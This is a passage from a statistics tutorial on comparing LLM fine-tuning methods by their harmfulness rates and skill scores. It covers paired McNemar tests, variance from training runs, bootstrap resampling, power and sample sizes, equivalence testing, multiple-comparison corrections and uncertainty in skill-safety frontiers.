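$$\mathrm{SE}_{B-A}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}=\sqrt{1.57^2+1.94^2}=2.49\ \text{points}$$

The 95% interval for the difference is 5.0 ± 4.9 points, or 0.1 to 9.9, which barely excludes zero. This calculation would be right if each model had answered its own 300 prompts. In fact both answered the same ones, and their labels line up like this:

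| | B2 harmful | B2 harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 harmful | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| A2 harmless | 22 | 254 | 276 |
| Total | 39 | 261 | 300 |

For a paired comparison, the team subtracts A2's label from B2's on every prompt. This gives 1 for the 22 prompts that only B2 fulfilled, −1 for the 7 that only A2 fulfilled and 0 for the rest. The mean is still 5 percentage points, but the variance of these differences is only $29/300-0.05^2=0.094$. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.094/300}$, or 1.77 points, and the interval runs from 1.5 to 8.5 points.

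McNemar's test reaches the same conclusion without assuming a bell curve. It ignores the 271 prompts with equal labels because they cannot show which model is more harmful. If the models were equally harmful, each of the other 29 prompts would be a coin flip between "only A2" and "only B2". The probability of seven or fewer heads in 29 flips is 0.4%. Doubling this to allow for a gap in either direction gives a p-value of 0.008, compared with 0.045 from the unpaired test.

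Pairing helps because both models find many of the same prompts hard to refuse. If the team happened to collect an unusually tempting set of prompts, both rates would rise, and the difference would hardly change. Miller writes the gain in terms of the correlation $\rho$ between the two models' labels:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2=\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B$$

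Here $\rho$ is 0.51, which roughly halves the variance of the difference. This is a realistic value for skill tests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score, which implies a correlation of about one half. Scores from two fine-tuned versions of the same base model may be more strongly correlated, though nobody seems to have measured this for competing fine-tuning methods.

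Two models can differ significantly even if their confidence intervals overlap, as the Wilson intervals for A2 and B2 do (5.4–11.6% and 9.7–17.3%). Two simple intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds $1.96(\mathrm{SE}_A+\mathrm{SE}_B)$, which is 6.9 points here. The unpaired test needs a gap of only 4.9 points and the paired test 3.5, so gaps between 3.5 and 6.9 points are significant on the paired test although the intervals overlap. Wang gives a similar example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. For models that solve about half the tasks, an unpaired comparison can detect gaps of 11 points and a paired one gaps of 8. If the evaluator also averages many answers per task, the smallest detectable gap falls to 2–4 points.

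Pairing is possible only if the evaluator stores every label with its prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when reasoning models should hand work to tools, used 5,000 problems but did not link the outcomes across conditions, so it could not run McNemar's test and called its claim of equivalence only suggestive. If the prompts form clusters, Miller applies the clustered standard error to the paired differences instead of the labels.

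### Adding the training runs

The paired interval applies to the two checkpoints. To claim something about the two methods, the team also has to allow for the training runs it could have had instead. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 3 points for each method. With $R$ runs per method, the variance of the difference grows by $2\times3^2/R$. If the prompt term stays at $1.77^2$, the result is:

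| Runs per method | Standard error, points | 95% interval, normal multiplier | 95% interval, $t$ multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | −4.0 to 14.0 | not available |
| 3 | 3.0 | −0.9 to 10.9 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| 5 | 2.6 | −0.1 to 10.1 | −0.3 to 10.3 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.6 to 9.4 | 0.6 to 9.4 |

With one run per method and an assumed seed effect of three points, the difference is no longer significant. Restoring significance takes six runs per method, or seven with the $t$ multiplier. Three points is a pessimistic assumption for models with rates near 10%, since the measured seed effects, scaled down to such rates, are between 0.6 and 1.7 points. The interval from one run per method would exclude zero if the seed effect were below 1.3 points, so it would at 0.6 but not at 1.7. A team with only one run per method cannot tell whether its seed effect is below 1.3 points.

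The normal multiplier of 1.96 is correct only if the standard deviation is known. A team usually estimates it from its own runs, and the estimate is often far too low. With three runs, it is less than half the true value 22% of the time, which makes the interval much too narrow. Student's $t$ distribution corrects for this with a larger multiplier that depends on the number of runs. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) multiplies the standard error from three pretraining seeds by 4.30 instead of 1.96. For comparing two methods with a shared standard deviation, the multiplier is 2.78 with three runs each, 2.31 with five and 2.10 with ten.

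The last column of the table widens the intervals by less than this because only the run term is estimated from a few runs, while the prompt term is estimated from 300 prompts. The Welch–Satterthwaite formula accounts for this mixture and gives a multiplier of 2.25 for three runs per method and 2.05 for five. The column also assumes that the estimated standard deviation happens to be 3.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) found a similar reversal in model compression, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. Singh compared two methods that each use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Across five different samples, the higher-scoring method changed in 5 of 8 combinations of model and test, so a study that used only one sample would have reported a winner that another sample could reverse.

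### The parts of the variance

The 3-point run term and the 1.77-point prompt term each contain smaller parts, and it matters which of them a larger study can reduce. Let $y_{mrik}$ be the label of answer $k$ to prompt $i$ from run $r$ of method $m$, and write it as a sum:

$$y_{mrik}=\mu_m+a_i+g_{mi}+u_{mr}+w_{mri}+\varepsilon_{mrik}$$

- $\mu_m$ is the method's true harmfulness rate.
- $a_i$ is how much easier or harder prompt $i$ is to refuse for both methods.
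- $g_{mi}$ is how much method $m$ departs from that on prompt $i$, for instance because its safety data include no examples of fraud.
- $u_{mr}$ is the amount by which run $r$ is more or less harmful overall.
- $w_{mri}$ is the particular effect of run $r$ on prompt $i$.
- $\varepsilon_{mrik}$ is the randomness of a single answer.

Now average the labels of each method over $R$ runs, $n$ prompts and $K$ answers, and subtract. The term $a_i$ appears in both averages and cancels, which is the gain from pairing. The other terms are independent, so their variances add. With $\sigma^2$ for the variance of each term, averaged over the two methods, the variance of the measured difference $\hat d$ is

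$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat d)=2\left(\frac{\sigma_u^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_g^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nR}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nRK}\right)$$

| Part | More runs | More prompts | More answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run, $\sigma_u^2$ | shrinks | no effect | no effect |
| Method by prompt, $\sigma_g^2$ | no effect | shrinks | no effect |
| Run by prompt, $\sigma_w^2$ | shrinks | shrinks | no effect |
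| Answer, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks |

Adding prompts does not shrink the run part, because it is not divided by $n$. A run that is 3 points too harmful stays that way on average over any set of prompts, so testing more prompts only gives a more precise estimate of that run's rate. With one run per method, a standard deviation of 3 points between runs and unlimited prompts, the half-width would still be 8.3 points. More runs cannot replace prompts either, because the method-by-prompt part is not divided by $R$. That part drops out only if the claim is limited to the fixed list of prompts.

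None of the three reduces the error from choices that stay fixed throughout a study, such as the temperature, the judge and the wording of the scoring instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends that evaluators either average over several such choices or report how much the result changes with each.

In the earlier hypothetical case, A2 always fulfils 10 prompts and fulfils 70 others on 20% of tries. If B2 always fulfils the same 10 prompts and fulfils the 70 on 41% of tries, which gives its 39 harmful answers, we would expect 23 prompts that only B2 fulfils and 8 that only A2 fulfils, close to the 22 and 7 in the table. Random answers contribute about 0.094 to the per-prompt variance of the difference between the models, and real differences between them contribute 0.008. Five answers per prompt would therefore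 cut the half-width of the paired interval for the two checkpoints from 3.6 to 1.9 points. The gain is much smaller for A2's rate alone, because extra answers don't reduce the variation in difficulty between prompts.

Wang found the same pattern in real data. In paired comparisons, randomness in the models' answers added more noise than the choice of questions for most pairs of models. One comparison used 500 programming tasks to test two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors in a paired test, and averaging the answers of five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

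Repeated answers stop helping as soon as run-to-run variance enters. All three designs below collect 1,500 answers per method. The calculation uses the hypothetical case, a standard deviation of 3 points between runs and no run-by-prompt part. (A new seed left the order of the prompts almost unchanged in Chang and colleagues' 150 models, so this part is probably small.)

| Runs | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Half-width for the difference between methods |
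|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 5 | 8.5 points |
| 1 | 1,500 | 1 | 8.5 points |
| 5 | 300 | 1 | 4.2 points |

The last design also gives a smaller margin than the ±5.1 points listed for five runs in the earlier table. That table held the whole prompt term fixed, but part of the term comes from variation in the answers, which averages out because each new run produces fresh ones. A team that hasn't separated this part from the rest should hold the whole term fixed, to be safe.

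### Estimating the variance from data

With several runs per method, the spread between the runs' harmfulness rates gives a first estimate of how much the rate varies from one training run to another. This spread also includes noise from the random answers, whose variance the team has to subtract. In the hypothetical case, random answers alone give B2's rate a standard deviation of 1.4 points over 300 prompts, so an observed standard deviation of 3.3 points between runs would mean that the training runs themselves contribute a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3.3^2-1.4^2}=3.0$ points. With few runs, this subtraction can produce a negative variance.

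A hierarchical model estimates all the parts together. It usually works with log-odds so that no rate can fall below zero:

$$\ln\frac{p_{mri}}{1-p_{mri}}=\alpha_m+a_i+g_{mi}+u_{mr}+w_{mri}$$

Here $p_{mri}$ is the chance that run $r$ of method $m$ fulfils prompt $i$. The model treats the $u_{mr}$ as draws from a normal distribution with an unknown spread, and does the same for the other effects. The software finds the spreads that fit the labels best, then converts the fitted model back into rates. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive language models are to rewording, shows that splitting variance in this way is equivalent to the classical analysis of variance.

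A mixed-effects regression helps a small study mainly by pooling information across models. If the team trains each of its six models twice and assumes that all six have the same run-to-run variance on the log-odds scale, it can estimate this variance from six pairs of runs instead of two, and the $t$ multiplier falls from 4.30 to 2.45. A Bayesian version can also start from measurements in earlier studies. It gives a range of plausible values for every variance component, and *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses such ranges to calculate how reliable a score would be with other numbers of models and prompts. The regression assumes that run effects are normally distributed, so it will fit badly if one run in three collapses, as perhaps happened in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*.

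The two-level bootstrap does not make this assumption. Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap, a version for models with several training seeds. It compares two fine-tuning methods as follows.

1. Draw $R$ runs at random from A's runs, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for B.
2. Draw $n$ prompts with replacement, and use the same prompts for both methods.
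3. Calculate both harmfulness rates from the drawn runs and prompts, and subtract.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Sellam and colleagues used a bootstrap to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in a language model, each with 25 training seeds and a test based on 60 occupations. The p-value for the difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. An error bar from the seeds alone would have made an uncertain result look clear. Resampling only the test items is probably the more common error in safety research, where most teams have a set of prompts but only one training run.

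If two methods start from the same set of base models, step 1 should draw the same base models for both, which pairs the runs as well as the prompts. In Sellam and colleagues' other experiment, the bias score varied between 0.1 and 0.7 across 25 base models, but further training on balanced data lowered it on most of them, and the paired bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.001. Giving methods A and B the same training seed on one base model does not pair the runs in this way, unless the seed affects both methods similarly.

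The bootstrap is unreliable with few runs because it can only resample the runs it has. With three runs, one in nine draws consists of the same run three times, and the bootstrap underestimates the variance between runs by a third on average. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) resampled three seeds together with the prompts and got wider intervals than with the seeds held fixed, but noted that three seeds give only three values to draw from. Even with five paired seeds that all favour the same method, *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) notes, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common test based on ranks, cannot reach a p-value below 0.05, because the smallest possible value is 2/32, or 0.06. In the same study, one effect of 0.0037 had an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075 when the researchers averaged the seeds. When they resampled at both levels, the interval ran from −0.0031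 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and they reported no effect.

Pooling all the answers makes the confidence interval too narrow, because the formula for independent labels divides the run variance by the number of labels instead of the number of runs. With five runs per method and 300 prompts, each method has 1,500 labels, and this formula gives an interval of 2.8 to 7.2 points. The correct interval, with a run effect of 3 points, is −0.1 to 10.1. If the two methods were equally harmful, a team that used the pooled formula would report a difference in about 40% of studies instead of 5%.

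### How many prompts and runs a study needs

Power is the chance that a study detects a difference that exists. To detect a gap $\delta$ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the standard error must be at most $\delta/2.8$, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. For two checkpoints, this gives the number of prompts:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,v}{\delta^2}$$

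where $v$ is the variance per prompt. To detect 8% against 13%, an unpaired comparison has $v=0.0736+0.1131=0.187$ and needs about 590 prompts per method. A paired one has $v=0.094$ and needs about 300. The gap between A2 and B3 is only 1 point, and if their labels correlate as strongly as those of A2 and B2, it would take about 5,500 paired prompts to detect. Miller's own worked example asks for 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap, from which he concludes that a new test should have at least 1,000.

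These numbers leave out the training runs. With unlimited prompts and a standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs, the number of runs per method is

$$R=2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If $\sigma$ is 3 points, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 6 runs of each method, and detecting a 2-point gap takes about 36. The $t$ correction adds about one run to each figure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used the same formula with a standard deviation of 4.4 points and 90% power. Detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 seeds per configuration, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would have taken about 40. The team did not have the resources for either.

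A real study has both limits at once. The table shows how many runs per method are needed to detect a 5-point gap, depending on what the prompt term includes.

| Prompts | Runs if the prompt term stays fixed | Runs if it is mostly answer noise, as in the hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 390 | 8 |
| 600 | 12 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 7 |
| Unlimited | 6 | 6 |

With 300 prompts, the prompt term alone takes up nearly all of the study's allowable error. If real differences between the methods cause it, the team needs more prompts, because no practical number of runs will be enough. If random answers cause most of it, eight runs are enough. A small pilot study with several answers per prompt can distinguish the two cases. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) did this for single models on a programming test. It found that the correlation between repeated answers to one task ranged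 from 0.59 to 0.95 depending on the model, so unlimited repetition could cut the variance of a model's score by 5% to 41%.

With one run per method, 300 prompts and a run effect of 3 points, the team in the invented example would detect a true 5-point gap only 19% of the time. A significant result would also overstate the gap, because a measured gap has to be at least 9 points, almost twice the true one, to count as significant. Kaplan saw a milder case. In a small preliminary run, harmful fine-tuning lowered a model's score on one safety dimension by about 18 points. Partly because of this result, he chose that dimension for the main study, where the drop was 12 points. Since measured gaps can be inflated in this way, a team should base its power calculation on the smallest gap that would matter rather than on the gap it measured.

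### Showing that safety is preserved

Papers on fine-tuning often claim that a method preserves safety because the harmfulness rate did not rise significantly. A study with 20 prompts could nearly always make this claim, because it has so little power to detect a rise. To support the claim, a study has to rule out any rise large enough to matter.

An equivalence test checks whether the difference between two fine-tuning methods is small enough to ignore. The researchers choose a margin $m$, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then test the hypothesis that the true difference is $m$ or more and the hypothesis that it is $-m$ or less. If they reject both at the 5% level, the difference is probably inside the margin. This procedure, called TOST (two one-sided tests), is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$. The interval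 is 90% because it leaves out 5% on each side.

A2 and B3 differ by 1 point. If their labels have a correlation of one half, the 90% interval for the difference between the two checkpoints runs from −1.5 to 3.5 points, so they are equivalent at a margin of 5 points but not at a margin of 3. If the run effect has a standard deviation of 3 points and each method has one run, the interval for the difference between the methods runs from −6.4 to 8.4 points, and equivalence can't be established at either margin.

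A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested how the software around a model affects its safety scores. It set a margin of 2 points, the smallest difference its team thought could affect a deployment decision. Having the model alternate between reasoning and using tools changed the scores significantly (p = 0.017), but the change was within the margin.

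Researchers have to fix the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they can choose one just wide enough to contain the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) and Kaplan both report the smallest margin that their data would support. The former calls this an exclusion bound, meaning that the data rule out larger effects, and does not call it equivalence. *PRISM* (2026) tested a margin of 7 points that a reviewer had suggested after the results were known, and labelled the test exploratory. Reporting the smallest supported margin helps readers who have their own margin in mind, but it cannot replace a decision about how much harm is acceptable.

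Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a margin stated in advance. He also analysed 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 78% of the newer ones, the test was too small either to detect a difference or to rule out one of 2 points.

The margin should also suit the base rate. A margin of 5 points seems strict for an exam score of 71%, but for a harmfulness rate of 8% it would allow a rise to nearly 13%, the gap between A2 and B2 that the earlier tests were meant to detect. A paper that claims only that fine-tuning did not make a model more harmful needs just one of the two tests, called a non-inferiority test, because it doesn't need to rule out a fall in harmfulness.

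The table shows how many prompts and runs are needed for 80% power if the true difference is zero. The prompt counts assume that two checkpoints disagree on 9.7% of prompts, as A2 and B2 do. The run counts assume unlimited prompts and a run effect of 3 points.

| Margin | Prompts, equivalence | Prompts, non-inferiority | Runs per method, equivalence | Runs per method, non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
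| 5 points | 330 | 240 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 points | 920 | 660 | 18 | 13 |
| 2 points | 2,070 | 1,490 | 39 | 28 |

Singh's published sample sizes for equivalence use the formula for non-inferiority. In a two-sided test, that formula gives about 60% power instead of the 80% he states, because the interval can cross the margin on either side. All the sample sizes in the table rise if the true difference is not zero, and they grow without limit as the difference approaches the margin.

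When two models agree on every prompt, the ordinary interval breaks down as it does for a rate of zero. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) tested a technique that speeds up a model by letting a smaller one draft its text. It used McNemar's test with an equivalence margin of 3 points, and 25 of 27 comparisons passed. The two that failed had a measured difference of exactly zero, so the simple interval was a single point and McNemar's test had no disagreements to count. In such cases, the rule of three can be used instead. If two models never disagree on 300 prompts, their true rate of disagreement is probably below 1%, and the gap between them cannot be larger than that rate.

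### Many comparisons

The six models in the invented example form 15 pairs. If all six were equally harmful and the team tested every pair at the 5% level, independent tests would give a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. The actual chance is somewhat lower because the tests share models.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $0.05/15$, the next with $0.05/14$ and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. The gap between A2 and B2, with a p-value of 0.008, stays significant if the team planned only three tests, A against B at each setting, since even $3\times0.008=0.024$ is below 0.05. If the team tested all 15 pairs, the gap stays significant only if most of the other pairs have even smaller p-values. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share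 of false alarms among the differences declared significant. It suits a first screening of many training recipes better than a final claim about one.

The correction must count every comparison the team made, including unpublished ones. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-analysed a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a test with about 14,000 questions. Nine models give 36 pairwise comparisons, and after Holm's correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. Only the average scores were public, so the tests had to be unpaired, and a paired analysis might have separated more of the models.

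Equivalence claims can also need correction for multiple tests, depending on what is claimed. *PRISM* made five separate equivalence claims, so it used 98% intervals instead of 90%. A paper that tests five prompt sets and reports the ones that passed needs the same kind of correction. If it instead claims that safety is preserved on all five sets, it needs no correction, because every test has to succeed and one lucky result is not enough.

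The simplest protection is to name one main comparison before training starts, such as the average gap between A and B over the three settings. That comparison needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and it uses data from all six models. The team can still report the other pairs if it marks them as exploratory.

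## Uncertainty in a whole frontier

At each of the three settings in the invented example, B's model is more harmful than A's, by 5, 5 and 3 points, but also more skilled, by 1, 1.5 and 1.5 points. The difference between A2 and B2 therefore depends both on where each model sits on its method's trade-off curve between skill and safety and on how far apart the two curves are. Only the gap between the curves makes one method better, because the team could make B's models safer and less skilled by adding safety data.

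### The gap at matched skill

To separate the two, the team can join each method's points with straight lines and compare the lines at the same skill score. Between two neighbouring points $(s_1,h_1)$ and $(s_2,h_2)$, the harmfulness at skill $s$ is

$$h(s)=h_1+\frac{s-s_1}{s_2-s_1}\,(h_2-h_1)$$

A2's skill score of 71.0% is halfway between B3's (69.5%) and B2's (72.5%), so B's line at that skill is halfway between their rates of 7.0% and 13.0%, at 10.0%. A2's rate is 8.0%, so the gap at matched skill is 2.0 points. The other 3.0 points of the 5.0-point gap between A2 and B2 arise because B2 is further up B's curve.

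| Skill score | Harmfulness, A | Harmfulness, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69.5% | 6.0% | 7.0% | 1.0 |
| 71.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 2.0 |
| 72.5% | 12.5% | 13.0% | 0.5 |
| 73.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% | 1.0 |

Both methods have models on either side of a given score only between 69.5% and 73.0%. The average gap over this range is 1.3 points, compared with 4.3 points averaged over the three settings.

A company could reach any point on the straight line between two models by splitting its requests between them at random. If it sent each request to A1 or A2 with equal probability, its service would have a skill of 72.0% and a harmfulness rate of 11.0%, halfway between the two models. A new model trained at a setting between 1 and 2 would probably do better, because both curves get steeper as skill rises, which suggests that the true curves lie below the straight lines between the measured points. If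 so, linear interpolation overstates the harmfulness of the method that has no model at a given skill, which is B at 71.0% and A at 69.5% and 72.5%. A parabola through each method's three points gives gaps of 1.75, 1.0 and 0.75 points at 69.5%, 71.0% and 72.5%, so even the skill at which A's lead is largest depends on how one joins the points.

Someone who has to deploy one of the six trained models cannot use a point on the line between two of them, so they would look for the least harmful model with at least the skill they need. If they need 71.0%, A's model has 8.0% harmfulness and B's has 13.0%. If they need 69.5% or 72.5%, B's model is one point safer. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) read their frontiers this way in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They study when a reasoning model should stop thinking and answer, plotting accuracy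 against the number of thinking tokens. For each token budget, they take the best accuracy available within it, without interpolating between measured stopping points.

### Errors in skill become errors in safety

A2's skill score has a standard error of 1.4 points. In a comparison at matched skill, this also adds error to the harmfulness comparison, because a model that looks 1.4 points too skilled gets compared with the wrong part of the other curve. The steeper the curve, the larger the added error. Near 71% skill, B's line rises by 2 points of harmfulness per point of skill, while A's rises by 1.3 below that score and by 3 above it. A 1.4-point error in skill therefore becomes an error of roughly 2 to 4 points in harmfulness, which is more than the 1.6-point standard error of A2's harmfulness rate.

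If $b$ is the slope, the standard error of the gap at matched skill is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{matched}}\approx\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\Delta h}^2+b^2\,\mathrm{SE}_{\Delta s}^2}$$

where $\mathrm{SE}_{\Delta h}$ and $\mathrm{SE}_{\Delta s}$ are the paired standard errors of the differences in harmfulness and skill. For A2 and B2, $\mathrm{SE}_{\Delta h}$ is 1.77 points. If the two models' exam results have a correlation of one half, $\mathrm{SE}_{\Delta s}$ is about 1.4. With a slope of 2, the result is 3.3 points, and the 95% interval for the 2.0-point gap runs from −4.6 to 8.6. Using both B2 and B3 to estimate B's curve averages out some of the error and narrows the interval to between −3.6 and 7.6. The paired test found a clear difference between A2 and B2, but the data cannot show whether A's curve lies below B's.

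This also means that enlarging the exam would help more than enlarging the set of harmful prompts. Using 5,000 exam questions instead of 1,000 would cut the standard error from 3.3 points to 2.2, while using 1,500 harmful prompts instead of 300 would cut it only to 2.9. These figures do not include training noise. A 4.4-point spread in skill between seeds, as in the Greek reasoning study, would make the gap at matched skill much more uncertain, unless runs that gain skill also gain harmfulness at about the slope of the curve.

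### Two axes at once

Plots often show uncertainty as a cross, with one 95% interval for skill and one for harmfulness. Both intervals contain their true values in only about 90% of studies, since $0.95^2=0.90$ and the exam questions and harmful prompts are separate samples. A joint confidence region covers the pair of true values 95% of the time. For a single checkpoint it is the ellipse of all candidate points $(s,h)$ that satisfy

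$$\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{\mathrm{SE}_s^2}+\frac{(\hat h-h)^2}{\mathrm{SE}_h^2}\le 5.99$$

The limit 5.99 is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Its square root is 2.45, so the ellipse extends 2.45 standard errors in each direction, compared with 1.96 for a single interval. A2's ellipse extends 3.5 points either way in skill and 3.8 in harmfulness, and B3 lies well inside it.

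With several training runs per setting, the team can estimate the region from the spread of the runs. The ellipse tilts if runs that learn more of the domain also lose more safety. Estimates from a few runs are even less precise for a two-dimensional spread than for a one-dimensional one. Hotelling's formula, the two-dimensional version of Student's correction, therefore replaces the multiplier of 2.45 with 3.2 for ten runs, 5 for five runs and 28 for three, the fewest that give a region.

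For a decision between two models, the chance that one dominates the other is often more useful than an ellipse. If the errors follow bell curves and the team starts with no opinion about either difference, this chance is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat s_P-\hat s_Q}{\mathrm{SE}_{\Delta s}}\right)\times\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat h_Q-\hat h_P}{\mathrm{SE}_{\Delta h}}\right)$$

for model $P$ dominating model $Q$. The first factor is the chance that $P$ is truly more skilled and the second the chance that it is truly safer. One can multiply them because the two tests use different questions. The table assumes a correlation of one half between any two models' labels.

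| Pair | Chance that A's model dominates | Chance that B's model dominates | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 and B3 | 22% | 11% | 67% |
| A1 and B2 | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| A2 and B2 | 15% | 0.2% | 85% |

A2 is almost certainly safer than B2, but there is only a 15% chance that it is also at least as skilled. In the two close pairs, there is a substantial chance that one of the models doesn't belong on the frontier, and it is hard to tell which from the data.

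### Resampling a frontier

A table that compares models in pairs becomes unwieldy as the number of models grows. The bootstrap covers all the models at once by rebuilding the whole frontier many times. If the team had several training runs per setting, it would follow these steps.

1. Draw 1,000 exam questions and 300 harmful prompts with replacement, and use the same draw for every model. If the prompts form clusters, draw whole clusters.
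2. For each setting of each method, draw from its training runs with replacement.
3. Average the skill score and the harmfulness rate over the drawn runs of each setting.
4. Apply the dominance rule to these averages and note which settings are on the frontier.
5. Interpolate both methods' curves at a fixed list of skill scores, for example every half point from 69.5% to 73.0%, and note the gap at each.
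6. Repeat all this 10,000 times.

The averaging in step 3 has to come before the dominance rule, because applying the rule to each run separately would produce a frontier of whichever runs happened to come out well.

When a model answers each question several times, all its answers to a question have to stay together in step 1. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ROM*, which tests a way to stop redundant reasoning.

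A report should include the share of bootstrap resamples in which each setting stays on the frontier. It should also include a band for the gap at matched skill, running from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled gaps at each skill score. Some resampled curves will not reach the ends of the skill range, so the band should cover only scores that nearly all of them reach.

The pooled frontier in the invented example is fragile, which we can see without running the bootstrap. In about 55% of resamples, neither A1 nor B2 dominates the other, and the same is true of A2 and B3 in about 67%. All six models can stay on the frontier only when both conditions hold, which happens in about 37% of resamples. The actual share is lower still, because dominance can also occur in other pairs.

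In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested methods that shorten the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They plotted the share of harmful prompts that received safe answers against the average length of the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B on the 400 text prompts of HarmBench, the frontier consisted of the original model, with 68.8% safe answers and 682 tokens, and a version trained with the TokenSkip method, with 65.3% and 500 tokens. In 10,000 paired resamples of the test examples, the TokenSkip model stayed on the frontier 99.8% of the time and the original model 91.2%. The frontier consisted of exactly these two models in only 30.8% of resamples, mostly because other models joined it.

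Two near-ties probably explain most of this. A model the team trained to prefer short, good answers averaged 648 tokens and answered 65.0% of the prompts safely, one prompt fewer than TokenSkip. It joins the frontier whenever a resample gives it a higher safety score than TokenSkip. Another model averaged 505 tokens, five more than TokenSkip, and joins whenever a resample gives it a lower average. If each model joined in a little under half of the resamples, independently of the other, the original set would stay unchanged in about 30% of them.

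On the three other tests, the original frontier reappeared in 68%, 77% and 95% of resamples. The 68% is for AgentHarm, which has 44 harmful tasks in four variants each. That figure is probably too high if the resampling treated the 176 variants as separate examples. Zeng and colleagues recommend reading a plotted frontier as a point estimate rather than an exact set.

A share of 91.2% also does not mean that the model has a 91.2% chance of being on the true frontier, because the resamples scatter around measured scores that already contain noise. A model whose measured score is too low will stay off the frontier in most resamples, even if its true score would put it there.

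Guan and colleagues drew a band around each frontier by resampling the questions, then the reasoning attempts within each question, and recomputing the best possible frontier in each of 10,000 resamples. Their bands are pointwise, so each covers the true value 95% of the time at a given token budget but is less likely to contain the whole true curve. For a claim such as "A is safer than B at every skill score", the team needs a simultaneous band. To build one, it divides the deviation at each skill score by its standard error, records the largest result in each resample, and uses the 95th percentile of those maximums in place of 1.96.

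Neither study accounts for variation between training runs. Zeng and colleagues tested one checkpoint per method with greedy decoding, and Guan and colleagues kept six models fixed, so their percentages and bands describe those particular models. With one run per setting, step 2 of the bootstrap draws the same run every time, so the output looks complete but includes no training noise. A frontier that stays the same in 95% of such resamples may still look quite different after retraining.

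### Hypervolume

Researchers sometimes want a single number for a frontier. The most common is the hypervolume, the area between the frontier and a fixed reference point that is worse than every model on both axes. Order a method's frontier points from the most skilled to the least, with skill scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and harmfulness rates $h_1, h_2, \dots$, and let $(s_0,h_0)$ be the reference point. The area consists of horizontal strips:

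$$\mathrm{HV}=\sum_i (s_i-s_0)(h_{i-1}-h_i)$$

With a reference point at 60% skill and 25% harmfulness, the areas of A's three strips add up to $13\times11+11\times6+8\times4=241$ and B's to $14\times6+12.5\times6+9.5\times6=216$. A larger area is better, so A is ahead by 25.

The choice of the reference point decides this result.

| Reference point (skill, harmfulness) | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
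| 60%, 25% | 241 | 216 | A by 25 |
| 68%, 30% | 98 | 102 | B by 4 |
| 60%, 100% | 1,216 | 1,266 | B by 50 |
| 0%, 100% | 6,976 | 6,846 | A by 130 |

For any reference point with a skill of at most 68% and a harmfulness of at least 19%, A's area minus B's is $230-3s_0-h_0$. When $s_0$ is 60, raising $h_0$ by one point adds 13 to A's area and 14 to B's, because the added strip is as wide as the difference in skill between the method's most skilled model and the reference point, and B1 is one point more skilled than A1. That one point is less than the standard error of either score. Four defensible reference points give two wins to each method, so a team that chooses the point after seeing the models can choose which method wins.

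The hypervolume also needs an error bar. If all labels have a correlation of one half, A's 25-point lead has a standard error of about 22 and an interval from −19 to 69, which still excludes variation between training runs. The bootstrap gives such an interval if the team calculates the hypervolumes in each resample.

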